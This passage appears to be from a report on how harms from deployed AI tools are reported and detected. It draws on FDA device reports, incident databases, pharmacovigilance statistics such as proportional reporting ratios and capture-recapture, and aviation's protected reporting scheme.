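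### What American device reports contain

The FDA has collected reports of harm from medical devices for decades, keeps them in a public database, and deals with manufacturers who know the rules. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports the FDA received from 2010 to 2023, an average of little more than one report per device.

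Two products accounted for 594 of the reports (63%): a laboratory system that identifies microbes (319) and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app (275). The four types of product with the most reports accounted for 82%. Babic and colleagues also write that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI, but the 98% is hard to reconcile with their table. By any of these figures, the FDA had received few or no reports about most AI devices.

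These two products aren't necessarily the worst. The FDA's database doesn't record how often people use each device, and Babic and colleagues suggest that the two manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting. A device with few reports may still be unsafe. A system that lets hospital staff monitor patients remotely had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send an emergency alert.

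Many reports lacked basic facts. These are the shares with no information in four fields:

| Missing information | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| When the event happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The counts given for the second row work out at 65% for AI devices, not 73%, but 65% is still well above the general figure. The first row matters most for small deployers because no report gives a location. Researchers therefore can't use these data to find out whether small clinics report less than hospitals, or whether a device that works well in one hospital does badly in another with different patients, which is a common problem with AI.

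Manufacturers often tried to get the missing details and failed. The maker of the glucose monitor noted in one report that the user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff, and in another that nobody had answered its messages. A small AI vendor that follows up with a busy teacher will probably have the same trouble.

The categories in the reports could also mislead. Two of the 943 reports each recorded the death of a person who used the glucose monitor. In one case the family said the device was not involved, and in the other there was no sign that it was. Babic and colleagues also object to a report of an injury to a heart patient who had wrongly received a negative result, because the company traced the error to a human analyst rather than its software. That objection is weaker, because the FDA's rules include user error among the possible causes of a reportable event, and the patient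 received the wrong result whoever made the mistake.

### Why wrong outputs fit the forms badly

The American system for reporting medical device problems developed around hardware such as stents and hip implants. A cracked implant involves one patient, one part and one date. Reports on AI devices follow the same pattern, and 91% describe a "malfunction", compared with 77% for devices without AI.

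An AI system can be badly wrong without malfunctioning in that sense. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If she turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still have been right, because one in five patients with that result should be healthy. If 100 patients get the same result and only 30 have the disease, the estimate is far too high, but none of the 70 healthy patients could have known this from their own result, and a form that describes one patient at a time cannot capture the error.

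Other problems never produce an event. A device can become less accurate because the patients have changed, for instance when a clinic starts serving older people. Doctors who find a tool useless may ignore it, and they have no malfunction to report. People can also misread a correct result. If software expresses a risk in a statistical unit that few doctors can convert into a probability, some will make wrong diagnoses even though the device is working correctly.

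The standard codes for device problems are also coarse. A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, sorted the FDA's reports up to August 2024 into 27 top-level categories. One category was for software problems, in both ordinary programs and AI. An analyst would have to read the reports in that category to tell a frozen screen from a wrong diagnosis.

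Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on changes to a device's training data and to the conditions in which people use it. That would shift some of the reporting work from clinics to manufacturers, which can see many patients' cases rather than single ones.

The invented sentence about suicidal thoughts would fit a device form fairly well because it is one wrong output about one person on one day, but the gender bias Rickman found in Gemma's summaries would not fit at all, because no single summary was wrong. Applying the American findings to these language-model tools involves some inference. Most of the reports concern microbes, blood sugar and heart scans, and many come from manufacturers with a legal duty that a note-taking vendor doesn't have. Both differences suggest an authority would learn even less about everyday AI tools in schools and councils.

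### How public databases collect incidents

Researchers who can't get official reports mostly turn to two public collections. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, held 1,460 incidents in mid-2026. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Mengesha and colleagues describe how each finds its cases.

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what to include, but 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions. Most of them read a news article about an incident and submit it without investigating, though some also set up keyword alerts or search in other languages. Submissions also include court filings, academic papers and social media posts.

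The OECD's monitor uses language models instead of volunteers to sort groups of articles from a commercial news service into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. The system processes news in four-day windows, so an arrest in March, a lawsuit in May and a settlement in October can become three incidents, even if they are all part of the same case. It also picks up general articles about a trend. This is one reason its total is so much larger, and the difference does not mean that the other database missed thousands of harms.

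Since both collections depend heavily on the news, they tend to favour the kinds of harm that journalists cover. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the harms most likely to be included are sudden, dramatic and obviously due to AI, with an English-speaking victim who has the means to speak out, while the least likely are slow and subtle, affect marginalised people and leave little or no record. Famous companies probably get extra attention too, because a journalist can write about ChatGPT without explaining what it is, whereas few readers have heard of the company that supplies their council's note-taking software.

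One of their case studies suggests how much the news can miss. The researchers looked for conversations in 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, an American user's thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries, six of them about individual people. Two others were general reports, one based on an OpenAI statement about its users, and the researchers' software counted these two as roughly 10,000 to 110,000 cases. The OECD's monitor had 77 entries, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles. They estimated the true number at about 4 million conversations, using OpenAI's figures on how often such conversations occur and how often ChatGPT responds badly, and assuming that other chatbots are similar. That estimate is rough, and most of those conversations presumably did not end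 in physical injury. But even if it is 100 times too high, there were about 40,000 such conversations, and the two databases described at most nine cases individually.

### A gun alert and a sentence in a file

On 20 October 2025, an AI system that scans school camera footage for guns sent an alert about a 16-year-old who had been holding a bag of Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The school district's security staff checked the images and cancelled the alert, but the principal did not realise this and contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the boy and searched him before they worked out that the bag had triggered the alert.

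The story spread worldwide within days without relying on a form or a legal duty to report. Everyone involved knew at once that something had gone wrong, and the police had the image that triggered the alert, so the link to AI was never in doubt. The boy and his family did not need permission to tell reporters what had happened.

Even so, it is unclear how an authority would have classified the incident. The vendor, Omnilert, maintained that its system had worked as intended, because its purpose is to flag possible threats quickly for people to check. By that account, the only failure was a breakdown in communication at the school, though the boy was in the same danger whether or not the system had malfunctioned.

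Suppose another school uses AI to summarise pupils' records when they change classes. One summary says a boy attacked other children, when he was the one attacked. For the rest of the year, his new teacher seats him alone and interprets his behaviour with that in mind. He doesn't know why, and his parents have never seen the file. If the teacher finds the mistake, she will probably blame whoever wrote the summary, and she couldn't lawfully show the summary to a reporter.

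It is hard to say which boy suffers more, since police with drawn guns could have killed the first and the second may lose a year of school. But only the first boy's case would appear in a database that relies on news, so a researcher who used it to rank the risks of AI in schools would put gun detection far above record summaries.

### Checking incidents against the law

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used the AI Incident Database to examine whether the safeguards regulators rely on are visible when AI fails. They selected 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, leaving out scams, misinformation and other deliberate misuse. They then used software to search the reports on each incident for signs that someone had met the requirements of the EU's AI Act and data protection law, and of a voluntary framework from NIST, the American standards agency.

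In 77.1% of the 480 incidents, Mumtaz and colleagues found no evidence of the post-market monitoring that the AI Act requires. Where the Act's duty to report serious incidents would have been relevant, 82.9% showed no evidence of a report. Internal monitoring detected only 24 of the incidents, while journalists, users, researchers, regulators or courts revealed the other 456. Mumtaz and colleagues rated 21 of the 24 internally detected incidents (87.5%) as at least partly compliant with the Act's monitoring rule, compared with 24 of the other 456 (5.3%).

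The comparison is partly circular. To decide whether an incident complied with the monitoring rule, the software searched for words about monitoring and checked how the incident had come to light. An incident detected by internal monitoring was therefore likely to score well on monitoring. The gap on the NIST framework was much smaller, at 95.8% against 58.1%. Mumtaz and colleagues also caution that organisations that monitor their AI may be better run in general, and that the database probably lacks many of the problems that organisations found and fixed quietly.

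The 77.1% depends on what reporters chose to write about, so it doesn't show that three-quarters of companies fail to monitor their products. An article about a wrongful arrest will rarely discuss the vendor's monitoring plan. In the same data, 57.5% of incidents involved someone withdrawing or suspending a system, which is news, but only 0.4% showed evidence of a data protection impact assessment, an internal document that few journalists see. A lesser problem is that the AI Act's monitoring duty had not started when these incidents happened, and many of them took place outside Europe.

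The researchers also treated missing information in two ways. When reports didn't show whether anyone had followed data protection law, they mostly recorded "insufficient evidence", the result for 92.2% of the 219 incidents where that law applied. When reports didn't mention monitoring, they mostly recorded non-compliance with the AI Act. If they had recorded "insufficient evidence" in both cases, the 77.1% would probably be much lower and the share of unknowns much higher.

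The finding that outsiders detected 95% of the incidents has the same weakness. It is true of the database, but the database can't include a school that notices a false sentence, corrects it and tells nobody. The study therefore can't show how often small deployers find their own problems.

An incident's absence from a news-based record is good evidence that it didn't happen only if reporters would probably have heard about it. Reporters would probably hear about it if an AI alert led American police to point their guns at another pupil, so a year without such a story would be mildly reassuring. A year without stories about false sentences in pupils' files is almost no evidence of how common those sentences are, because there would be hardly any stories even if schools had ten thousand such sentences.

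## How losses combine, and when a pattern still becomes visible

A report about an AI tool can get lost at the council, at the vendor or on the way to an authority. Each loss applies only to the reports that survived the one before, so the surviving shares multiply, and several moderate losses can leave almost no reports. Nobody has measured these losses for AI, so the examples below about note-taking tools use invented figures. They illustrate the arithmetic and don't predict how many reports a real authority would get.

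### Multiplying the losses

The expected number of reports is the number of harms times the chance of passing each stage. Suppose a note-taking tool causes 1,000 harms in a year:

| Stage | Chance of passing | Reports left |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the harm | 0.4 | 400 |
| They tie it to the tool | 0.5 | 200 |
| They report it inside the organisation | 0.3 | 60 |
| The organisation tells the vendor | 0.4 | 24 |
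| The vendor passes it on to an authority | 0.2 | 4.8 |

The five chances multiply to 0.0048, so the authority can expect about 5 reports. No single stage stops nearly all reports, since even the vendor passes on one in five.

If training doubled the share of problems that staff report internally, from 0.3 to 0.6, the authority would get about 10 reports instead of 5. Even if staff reported every harm they had tied to the tool, the authority would get only 16. Raising all five chances by half would produce about 36 reports, because 1.5 to the fifth power is about 7.6.

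Epidemiologists use the same calculation in reverse to estimate how many people get food poisoning. *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* starts from laboratory-confirmed cases and scales up to account for people who never saw a doctor, gave no sample or whose sample was never tested. *The burden of legionnaires’ disease in Belgium, 2013 to 2017* gives the rule for each stage, which is to multiply by 1/x if a share x of cases gets through. In the note-taking example, each report that arrives would stand for about 208 harms.

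Researchers can sometimes measure each stage. *Nontyphoidal Salmonella Infection, Guangdong Province, China, 2012* found that 38.6% of people with diarrhoea sought medical care. Hospitals collected samples from 45.3% of the cases they registered and tested 29.9% of those samples. Multiplying the three rates shows that only about 5% of cases were tested by a laboratory.

The multiplication works only if each figure is a share of the cases that passed the previous stage. The 45.3% in Guangdong is a share of patients who had already come to hospital, not of everyone who was ill. Multiplying averages taken across all harms would give the wrong answer, because harms that are easy to notice are often also easy to trace. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 harms are obvious and 500 are subtle. Staff notice 70% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, or 400 in total. They can trace the same shares of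 those noticed harms to the tool, which leaves 245 obvious harms and 5 subtle ones. Multiplying the two overall averages, 0.4 and 0.4, would predict 160 traced harms, but the real number is 250. Nearly all of them are obvious, so the authority would also get a distorted picture of what the tool does wrong.

Correction factors for under-reporting don't transfer well from one place to another. *Food safety challenges and One Health within Europe* cites estimates, based on infections in Swedish travellers, that there were 47 campylobacter infections for every reported one in the EU as a whole, and 40,000 for every reported one in Bulgaria. These estimates are very uncertain, but they are a good reason not to take a factor from medicines, or from one country's schools, and apply it to AI tools elsewhere.

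### How many harms it takes to get three reports

An authority with a small staff can't investigate every complaint. Suppose it looks into a product once it has three reports, and that reports arrive independently of each other. Their number then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. If the expected number is m, the chance of getting at least three is:

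1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2)

| Harms in a year | Expected reports | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.48 | 1% |
| 300 | 1.44 | 18% |
| 500 | 2.4 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 4.8 | 86% |
| 2,000 | 9.6 | More than 99% |

Within the year, the authority will probably notice a tool that harms 1,000 people but almost certainly not one that harms 100. Small vendors' products could therefore go unnoticed for years even if they are more dangerous per use than a market leader's.

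Better reporting helps most where reports are scarce. Doubling the share of harms that get through one stage doubles the expected number of reports, but for a tool that harms 100 people, it raises the chance of at least three reports from about 1.3% to 7.3%, more than a fivefold increase.

Splitting reports between authorities has the opposite effect. If the 4.8 expected reports are split equally among an AI authority, a data protection authority and an equality body that don't share them, the chance that at least one of them receives three or more falls from 86% to 52%.

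Real reports are unlikely to be fully independent, because a council that finds one false sentence may search its files and report several at once. If reports always came in groups of three, the chance of reaching the threshold would be 80% for 1,000 harms and 15% for 100. Clustering would make rare harms easier to detect, though three reports from one council might reflect a local problem, such as a bad microphone.

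### Comparing products without knowing how much people use them

Three reports may be alarming if a product has a hundred users but trivial if it has a million. Medicine regulators often don't know how many people take a drug, so they compare the mix of problems people report for it with the mix for other drugs. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed a simple version of this comparison with data from Britain's Yellow Card scheme. The PRR is the share of a drug's reports that concern a particular reaction, divided by the same share for other drugs.

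Here is the calculation for an imaginary authority with 1,000 reports about note-taking tools:

| | Invented statements | Other problems | All reports | Share invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 12 | 28 | 40 | 30% |
| All other tools | 96 | 864 | 960 | 10% |

The PRR is 30% divided by 10%, or 3, so invented statements make up three times the share of complaints about tool A that they do for other tools. Evans and colleagues required at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the numbers are from those expected if the products did not differ, and above roughly 4, chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Tool A's value is about 16, and it meets all three conditions. The result would be a signal, which is a pattern in reports strong enough to justify an investigation.

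A signal doesn't prove that the product is at fault. When Evans and colleagues tested the method on the 15 new drugs with the most reports, it produced 481 signals. Of these, 70% were reactions that doctors already knew about and 13% were probably due to the patients' illnesses. The remaining 17%, about 80 signals, needed further evaluation.

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) still works well if under-reporting is uniform. If people report one harm in 20 for every product and every kind of problem, each problem's share of a product's reports stays the same, apart from chance. The method fails if a newspaper story about invented statements leads tool A's users to report them more often than other users do. It also fails if every tool runs on the same faulty model, because invented statements then make up the same share of each tool's reports and the PRR is 1.

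The authority also needs to know which product each report is about. Suppose three quarters of tool A's users write only "our note-taking tool", so the authority files their reports with the rest. Tool A is left with 10 reports, of which 3 concern invented statements. Its PRR is still 2.8, but chi-squared falls to 3.9, just below the threshold for a signal.

Missing version numbers can hide a new fault. Suppose 8 of the 20 reports about a product's latest version concern invented statements, compared with 18 of the 180 about older versions. If 10% of reports about other tools concern invented statements, the latest version has a PRR of 4. But if nobody records the version, all 200 reports are counted together, 26 of them concern invented statements, and the product's PRR is only 1.3.

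An authority has a similar problem if it doesn't know which model a product runs on. Three vendors whose products share a model might each have two reports of the same fault. No product reaches the minimum of three cases, though the model has six.

The categories also have to be consistent. One school may call a false statement a "hallucination", another a "wrong output" and a third a "data error". According to Sidhu and colleagues, there is still no standard way of classifying AI incidents, so an authority would have to read and sort the reports before it could calculate anything.

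### What no reports means

The rule of three, by which n harmless uses put the true rate of harm below 3/n with 95% confidence, assumes that somebody would have noticed and recorded any harm. If people report only a share r of harms, then n uses with a harm rate of p should produce n × p × r reports. The chance of getting none falls to 5% when that number reaches 3, so the limit becomes:

3/(n × r)

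For a tool with 100,000 uses and no reports, the limits are:

| Share of harms reported | Upper limit, harms per 100,000 uses |
|---|---|
| All | 3 |
| 6%, from the median for medicines in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* | 50 |
| 0.48%, from the five-stage example | About 600 (625 before rounding) |

A vendor that has received no complaints after 100,000 summaries might think its tool harms at most three people in 100,000. If reports get lost as they do in the five-stage example, the tool could have harmed about 600 people without a single report reaching the vendor.

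These are upper limits, not estimates, so the tool may have harmed nobody. Their accuracy depends on the guess for r, which may be much lower for subtle harms than for obvious ones. If people report one subtle harm in 10,000, the limit is 30% of all uses, which is too high to be of much use to an authority.

Medical researchers apply the rule of three mainly to clinical trials, where staff follow each patient. Even there, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm before concluding anything from a count of zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that official guidance advises against using spontaneous reports to estimate how common a side effect is. The adjusted formula is therefore best used to show how little can be ruled out when there are no reports.

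There is direct evidence of this problem for one kind of AI, self-driving cars. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared those reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had no self-driving incidents in over half of the months, although companies reported at least one collision in every month. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.123, where 0 means they were unrelated and 1 means they rose and fell together perfectly. Allowing for delays in news coverage barely raised the correlation.

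Many of the collisions were presumably minor, and a public database can't be expected to list them all. But council software gets far less press than self-driving cars, so the harms it causes are probably even less likely to be listed.

California's companies also have to report how far their cars drive. Abraham and colleagues found that the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat from December 2020 to November 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall, though the trend was not statistically significant. Without the mileage, no one could have told that the cars might be getting safer. For an AI tool in a school or clinic, an authority would usually have to ask the vendor for n before using either version of the rule of three.

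### Estimating the hidden total from two lists

Comparing two incomplete lists of harms can give an estimate of how many are on neither. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch are marked.

Suppose a vendor has heard about 60 false sentences from its customers, and an authority has heard about 50 from families. Ten are on both lists. The vendor therefore knows about 10 of the authority's 50 cases, or 20%. If it also knows about 20% of all cases, its 60 cases imply a total of 300. The formula is:

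total = first list × second list ÷ cases on both

The lists contain 100 different cases between them, so about 200 are missing from both.

*Use of the Capture-Recapture Method* (Rey, Gras and colleagues, 2022) estimates the number of kidney injuries caused by drugs at a French university hospital from the overlap between two lists of cases. For a six-month period, a search of hospital records found 445 cases and the national reporting database had 36, with 27 on both lists. The capture-recapture formula gives an estimated total of 593 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 485 to 702. Staff had reported only 6.1% of that total, though French law requires health professionals to report such cases.

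The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more or less likely to be on the other. This is often false, because serious cases tend to appear on both. In the French study, 52.8% of the reported injuries were of the most severe grade, compared with 17.7% of those found only in hospital records. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) warns that this kind of link between lists is common in public health and makes the estimate too low.

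The error can be very large. Suppose a tool writes 1,000 false sentences, 200 blatant and 800 subtle. Each list contains a random half of the blatant ones and none of the subtle ones, so each has 100 cases and they share 50. The formula gives a total of 200, which is correct for the blatant sentences but leaves out all 800 subtle ones.

The estimate is also too low if one list feeds the other. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, found that standard methods can be seriously biased when organisations refer people directly to each other. AI reporting rules require such referrals. In the EU, vendors of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to authorities. If the vendor in the example forwards 20 more of its cases, the authority has 70 and the lists share 30. The estimate drops from 300 to 140, though the number of false sentences hasn't changed.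 An analyst could avoid this by leaving out forwarded reports, but only if the authority had recorded where each report came from.

Poor matching instead inflates the estimate. If privacy rules remove names and dates, an analyst may recognise only 5 of the 10 shared cases, and the estimate doubles to 600. Rey and colleagues could match cases reliably because they had access to the original medical records.

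*Using the capture-recapture method to estimate the human immunodeficiency virus-positive population* warns that a small overlap between two lists makes the estimate unstable. If the lists contain 60 and 50 cases, three shared cases imply a total of 1,000, while two imply 1,500. With so few reports about AI, a single match could often change the estimate this much.

More complicated models can allow for some links between lists, but the data can't show which model is right. According to *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021), models that fit the observed data equally well can give arbitrarily different totals, and researchers should not publish an estimate unless they can justify an assumption about the missing cases. That standard would probably rule out an estimate based on the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, since both rely on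 the news. A more promising pair would be a vendor's complaints and an independent check of recordings against files. Where no estimate is justified, the number of different cases on the lists is still a useful minimum, which is how Mengesha and colleagues use public incident databases.

### When a few reports are enough

Medicine regulators have removed many dangerous drugs even though doctors report only a small share of adverse reactions. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found that case reports were the best evidence available for 71% of the withdrawals. Regulators and companies often acted without a trial or a large study, so an authority can discover a danger without hearing about most of the harm it causes.

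The study includes only withdrawn drugs, so it can't show how many dangers went undiscovered. Some withdrawals may also have been mistakes. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, which covers 95 products withdrawn at least partly because of deaths, describes the evidence as poor overall. Case reports supported 35% of withdrawals among drugs launched from 2000 to 2008, a smaller share than for earlier drugs, though that figure covers only 26 products.

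Discovery could also be slow. The median time from the first published report of a reaction to the first withdrawal was six years overall and three years for drugs launched after 1960. Onakpoya and colleagues found that earlier first reports did not lead to faster withdrawals. Most AI products would be very different after six years.

Medicine also has a large organisation that looks for patterns in reports. According to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the EU's database received nearly 1.8 million reports in 2025, including follow-ups. The agency's staff examined 1,201 potential signals in detail, and its safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals, about 85% of which drew on the database. Even if most reactions go unreported, 1.8 million reports provide a good basis for comparison, whereas an AI authority with 50 reports a year would have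 very little to compare a new report with.

A few reports are most informative when the harm rarely happens without the product. If an authority would normally expect 0.1 cases of a harm in a year, the chance of three or more by coincidence is about 1 in 6,500. If it would normally expect three cases, the chance of three or more is 58%. The European Medicines Agency's *Signal management* describes a list of serious conditions, often caused by medicines, that regulators consider worth special attention. The list excludes conditions that are common in the general population.

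The harm must also be striking enough for someone to report it, and the report must identify the product. Someone then has to collect the reports in one place, have time to read them, and be able to demand more information from the company. Widespread use helps too, because when a product causes a very large number of harms, several can be reported even if the share reported is tiny.

Some AI harms meet these conditions. Police almost never point guns at a pupil over a bag of crisps, so one report was enough to raise questions about the gun detection system. Expert readers can also learn more from a few reports than a statistical program can. Abraham and colleagues' program found little in the self-driving incidents that matched California's collision records. By reading the reports, the researchers identified two major changes, when the company Cruise began operating in California in 2022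 and when it stopped in 2023. But they already knew the industry's history, which must have made the changes easier to recognise.

AI faults can also be easier to confirm than drug reactions, because an investigator can sometimes reproduce them. A doctor can't ethically give a patient a drug again just to test whether it made her skin peel. But if an engineer reruns the mother's transcript and the false sentence about suicide keeps appearing, one well-documented report is enough to show that the tool is faulty, though not how often it fails in use.

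Subtler harms meet almost none of these conditions. The gender bias that Rickman found, for example, gives no social worker a reason to complain, so making reporting easier would not help.

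## What raises reporting, and what finds harms without it

An hour of training can multiply the number of drug reactions that doctors report, but the effect wears off within a year or so. Most tests of ways to raise reporting come from medicine, so applying their results to a school or council is an inference. Somebody has to look deliberately for faults that staff can't see, such as the gender bias in Gemma's summaries.

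### Training visits in Portugal

*An educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Figueiras, Herdeiro and colleagues, 2006) reports a trial covering every doctor in the national health service in northern Portugal. Whole areas were assigned at random, which made trained doctors less likely to pass the lesson on to the comparison group. Between March and July 2004, 1,388 doctors in four areas received one-hour educational visits on training needs identified in an earlier study, and 5,063 doctors in 11 areas received none.

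The visits added about 90 reports per 1,000 doctors a year and multiplied the reporting rate by about ten. The tenfold figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 4 to 28), partly because so few areas had visits. Reports of serious reactions rose about sixfold, so the extra reports weren't all trivial. But the rate started at 7.6 reports per 1,000 doctors a year, so even after the increase doctors sent only about one report a year for every ten doctors.

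The difference between the groups was greatest in the first four months and remained statistically significant for 12 months. The effects of other programmes also faded. *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting* describes a medical centre where posters, lectures, online lessons and reminders led to 74 times as many reports as in the control group. The number then gradually fell. In *The Role of an Interventional Program for Improving Pharmacovigilance*, a children's facility received no reports 12 months after its programme.

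García-Abeijon and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the training periodically and adding new information each time. The new information matters because when the Portuguese centre ran more workshops in 2007, many participants already knew the subject and didn't think they needed to hear it again. Reports rose much less than after the first round.

Written reminders seem to do little to raise reporting of adverse drug reactions, but more active training may help. *Interventions to improve spontaneous adverse drug reaction reporting by healthcare professionals* (Paudyal, Al-hamid and colleagues, 2020) pooled five randomised trials of such training and found that it raised reporting about 3.5 times. Two Swedish trials of emails and letters found no significant rise. The review rated the evidence as weak, and none of the trials had a low risk of bias. Official labels may not raise reporting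 quickly either. The EU lists some medicines for additional monitoring. *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?* (Segec, Slattery and colleagues, 2020) found no immediate rise in reports for any of 11 substances added to the list, but did find some gradual increase.

A council that emails its social workers a reminder to report AI errors can therefore expect little effect. An hour-long session in which they compare real AI summaries with what people said would probably do more, especially if it were repeated the next year with different mistakes.

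### Shorter forms and help with filling them in

In 2015, officials in western Normandy gave the region's family doctors a short online form for reporting drug side effects, which they could complete with the patient in the room. The form asked for the name of the patient's pharmacy, so that staff at the regional drug safety centre could look up the patient's other medicines. Trenque, Rabiaza and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of a simplified pharmacovigilance tool for general practitioners*, counted 198 reports from these doctors in the five years before the form and 722 in the five years after. The increase lasted for the whole period, unlike the gains from training, but only 204 of the 1,290 doctors sent a report in those second five years.

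Putting a reporting form inside software that people already use can also raise reporting. In a British pilot with family doctors, reports of adverse drug reactions rose 44%, from 3,279 to 4,716. The country then began introducing the technology in general practices nationwide, according to *UK veterinary professionals’ perceptions and experiences of adverse drug reaction reporting*. A Danish hospital got a larger proportional rise, from 30 reports to 162, with a service that completed the report for any doctor who needed help. Both sets of figures come from a review by Ribeiro-Vaz, Silva and colleagues (2016), *How to promote adverse drug reaction reports using information systems*. Across the seven projects in the review with usable numbers, reports roughly doubled.

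Having someone else do the paperwork also proved cheapest in northern Portugal. Ribeiro-Vaz, Santos and Cruz-Correia (2016), in *Promoting adverse drug reaction reporting*, compared reports from the two years before and after each of these measures:

| Measure | Extra reports | Cost per extra report |
|---|---|---|
| Safety centre's staff visited three allergy departments to collect cases | 321 | €1.96 |
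| Link to the form in hospitals' patient records | 136 | €15.59 |
| First workshops, 2004 | 265 | €20.31 |
| Telephone interviews | 48 | €41.67 |
| Second workshops, 2007 | 42 | €123.81 |

Only four doctors in the allergy departments took part, while the link was available to about 15,000 hospital staff. Allergy clinics see unusually many drug reactions, so other departments would probably produce fewer reports per visit, and the reports provide little evidence about other kinds of harm. The rise after the link appeared was also small enough to be due to chance. The costs cover only obtaining the reports, not analysing them.

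A note-taking tool could do much of this paperwork automatically. A button beside each summary could attach the draft, the social worker's edits, the software version and the name of the underlying model, so she would only have to type one line about what was wrong. An authority needs these details to compare products, and she doesn't know most of them. The council would first have to agree on who may see the text.

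### Feedback, payment and targets

Many people say they would report more if they heard back, but researchers have rarely tested this. In one review that Aung and colleagues summarise, feedback to reporters made up 5.3% of the strategies for raising reporting. Giving feedback is inexpensive and polite. A social worker who learns that her report led to a fix has a reason to send another, but the size of the effect is unknown.

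Incentives have coincided with large increases in reporting. Paudyal and colleagues found rises of 59% with lottery tickets, 379% at a Saudi hospital that offered rewards such as extra leave, and 855% in China with a mix of rewards and penalties. None of these results came from a randomised trial. Paying for each report could also encourage people to send in trivial ones, and few schools have money for it.

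Wales instead introduced an official measure, the National Reporting Indicator, in April 2014 to track reports to the Yellow Card scheme. *Changes in suspected adverse drug reaction reporting* (2022) found that Welsh family doctors sent 271 reports in the year before, 665 in the first year and 870 in the second, a rise of 221% over two years, compared with 37% in England. Reports from other groups in Wales hardly changed, which makes it more likely that the indicator caused the rise. Family doctors' reporting was still rising in 2018–19, perhaps because the indicator stayed in place, whereas a training visit lasts only an hour.

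### How aviation protects people who report

American pilots can have a selfish reason to report their own mistakes. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), can spare them a penalty. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how it works:

1. A pilot, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else sends NASA a report. A strip on the form carries the reporter's name and contact details.
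2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If so, it forwards the report to the relevant agencies with the names still on it.
3. For all other reports, NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it to the reporter as a receipt. It keeps no copy, though it can use the details to ask questions first.
4. NASA removes everything else that could identify the people involved and looks for hazards.

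The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone. If it learns of the same violation another way, it can still investigate and record it, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if four conditions hold. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the person in violation during the previous five years. The person must prove, for instance with the stamped strip, that they sent the report within ten days of the violation or of when they should have known about it.

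Analysts at NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System cannot also work for the FAA or an airline, according to NASA. The system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month (over 2.3 million in total, according to NASA's *CALLBACK*), so people evidently trust it, but the total doesn't show what share of incidents they report.

### A version for schools and clinics

A version for schools or clinics would also need an independent office to receive reports, but its promise of protection would have to bind more organisations. The FAA can waive its own penalties, whereas a nurse who reports an AI error may face action from her employer, her professional regulator and the data protection authority. To protect her, a government would probably need a law, or at least an agreement between all three.

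Copying the aviation rules exactly would also exclude many of the people with the most to hide. A doctor who pastes notes into a personal ChatGPT account does so deliberately, and would fail the first condition even if the wrong dose in the letter was an honest mistake. The scheme would have to protect reports of errors even when the reporter chose to use the tool, much as a standing amnesty would.

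Reports from small places are harder to anonymise. A report about a deaf pupil at a village primary school could identify the pupil and the teacher without naming either. The office could replace the school's name with its region and type, but it would have to keep the product, version and task, because the report would be useless for comparing tools without them.

Even when the person who reports an error is protected, the harm must still be put right. An anonymous report to a distant office does not help the mother if the false sentence about suicide is still in her file. The council would still have to correct the file and, where appropriate, tell her. Serious harm would need an ordinary investigation, as aviation accidents do, so protected reporting would suit errors that staff caught in time.

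### Sentinel sites

An authority can train a few sites to report often instead of asking every site for occasional reports. The FDA launched such a network, the Medical Product Safety Network (MedSun), in 2002. The agency says hospitals had under-reported heavily until then.

According to the FDA's *Adverse Event Program for Medical Devices* (2020), the agency's MedSun program had 300 sites, which received posters and badge cards but no payment. The FDA expected about 18 reports a year from each site. Each report took about half an hour, usually of a hospital risk manager's time, so a site would spend about nine hours a year on reporting. About 90% of the reports were voluntary, such as those about near misses. According to the FDA's *MedSun* page, staff contact the site to clarify each problem, then share the lessons without naming the site or patient.

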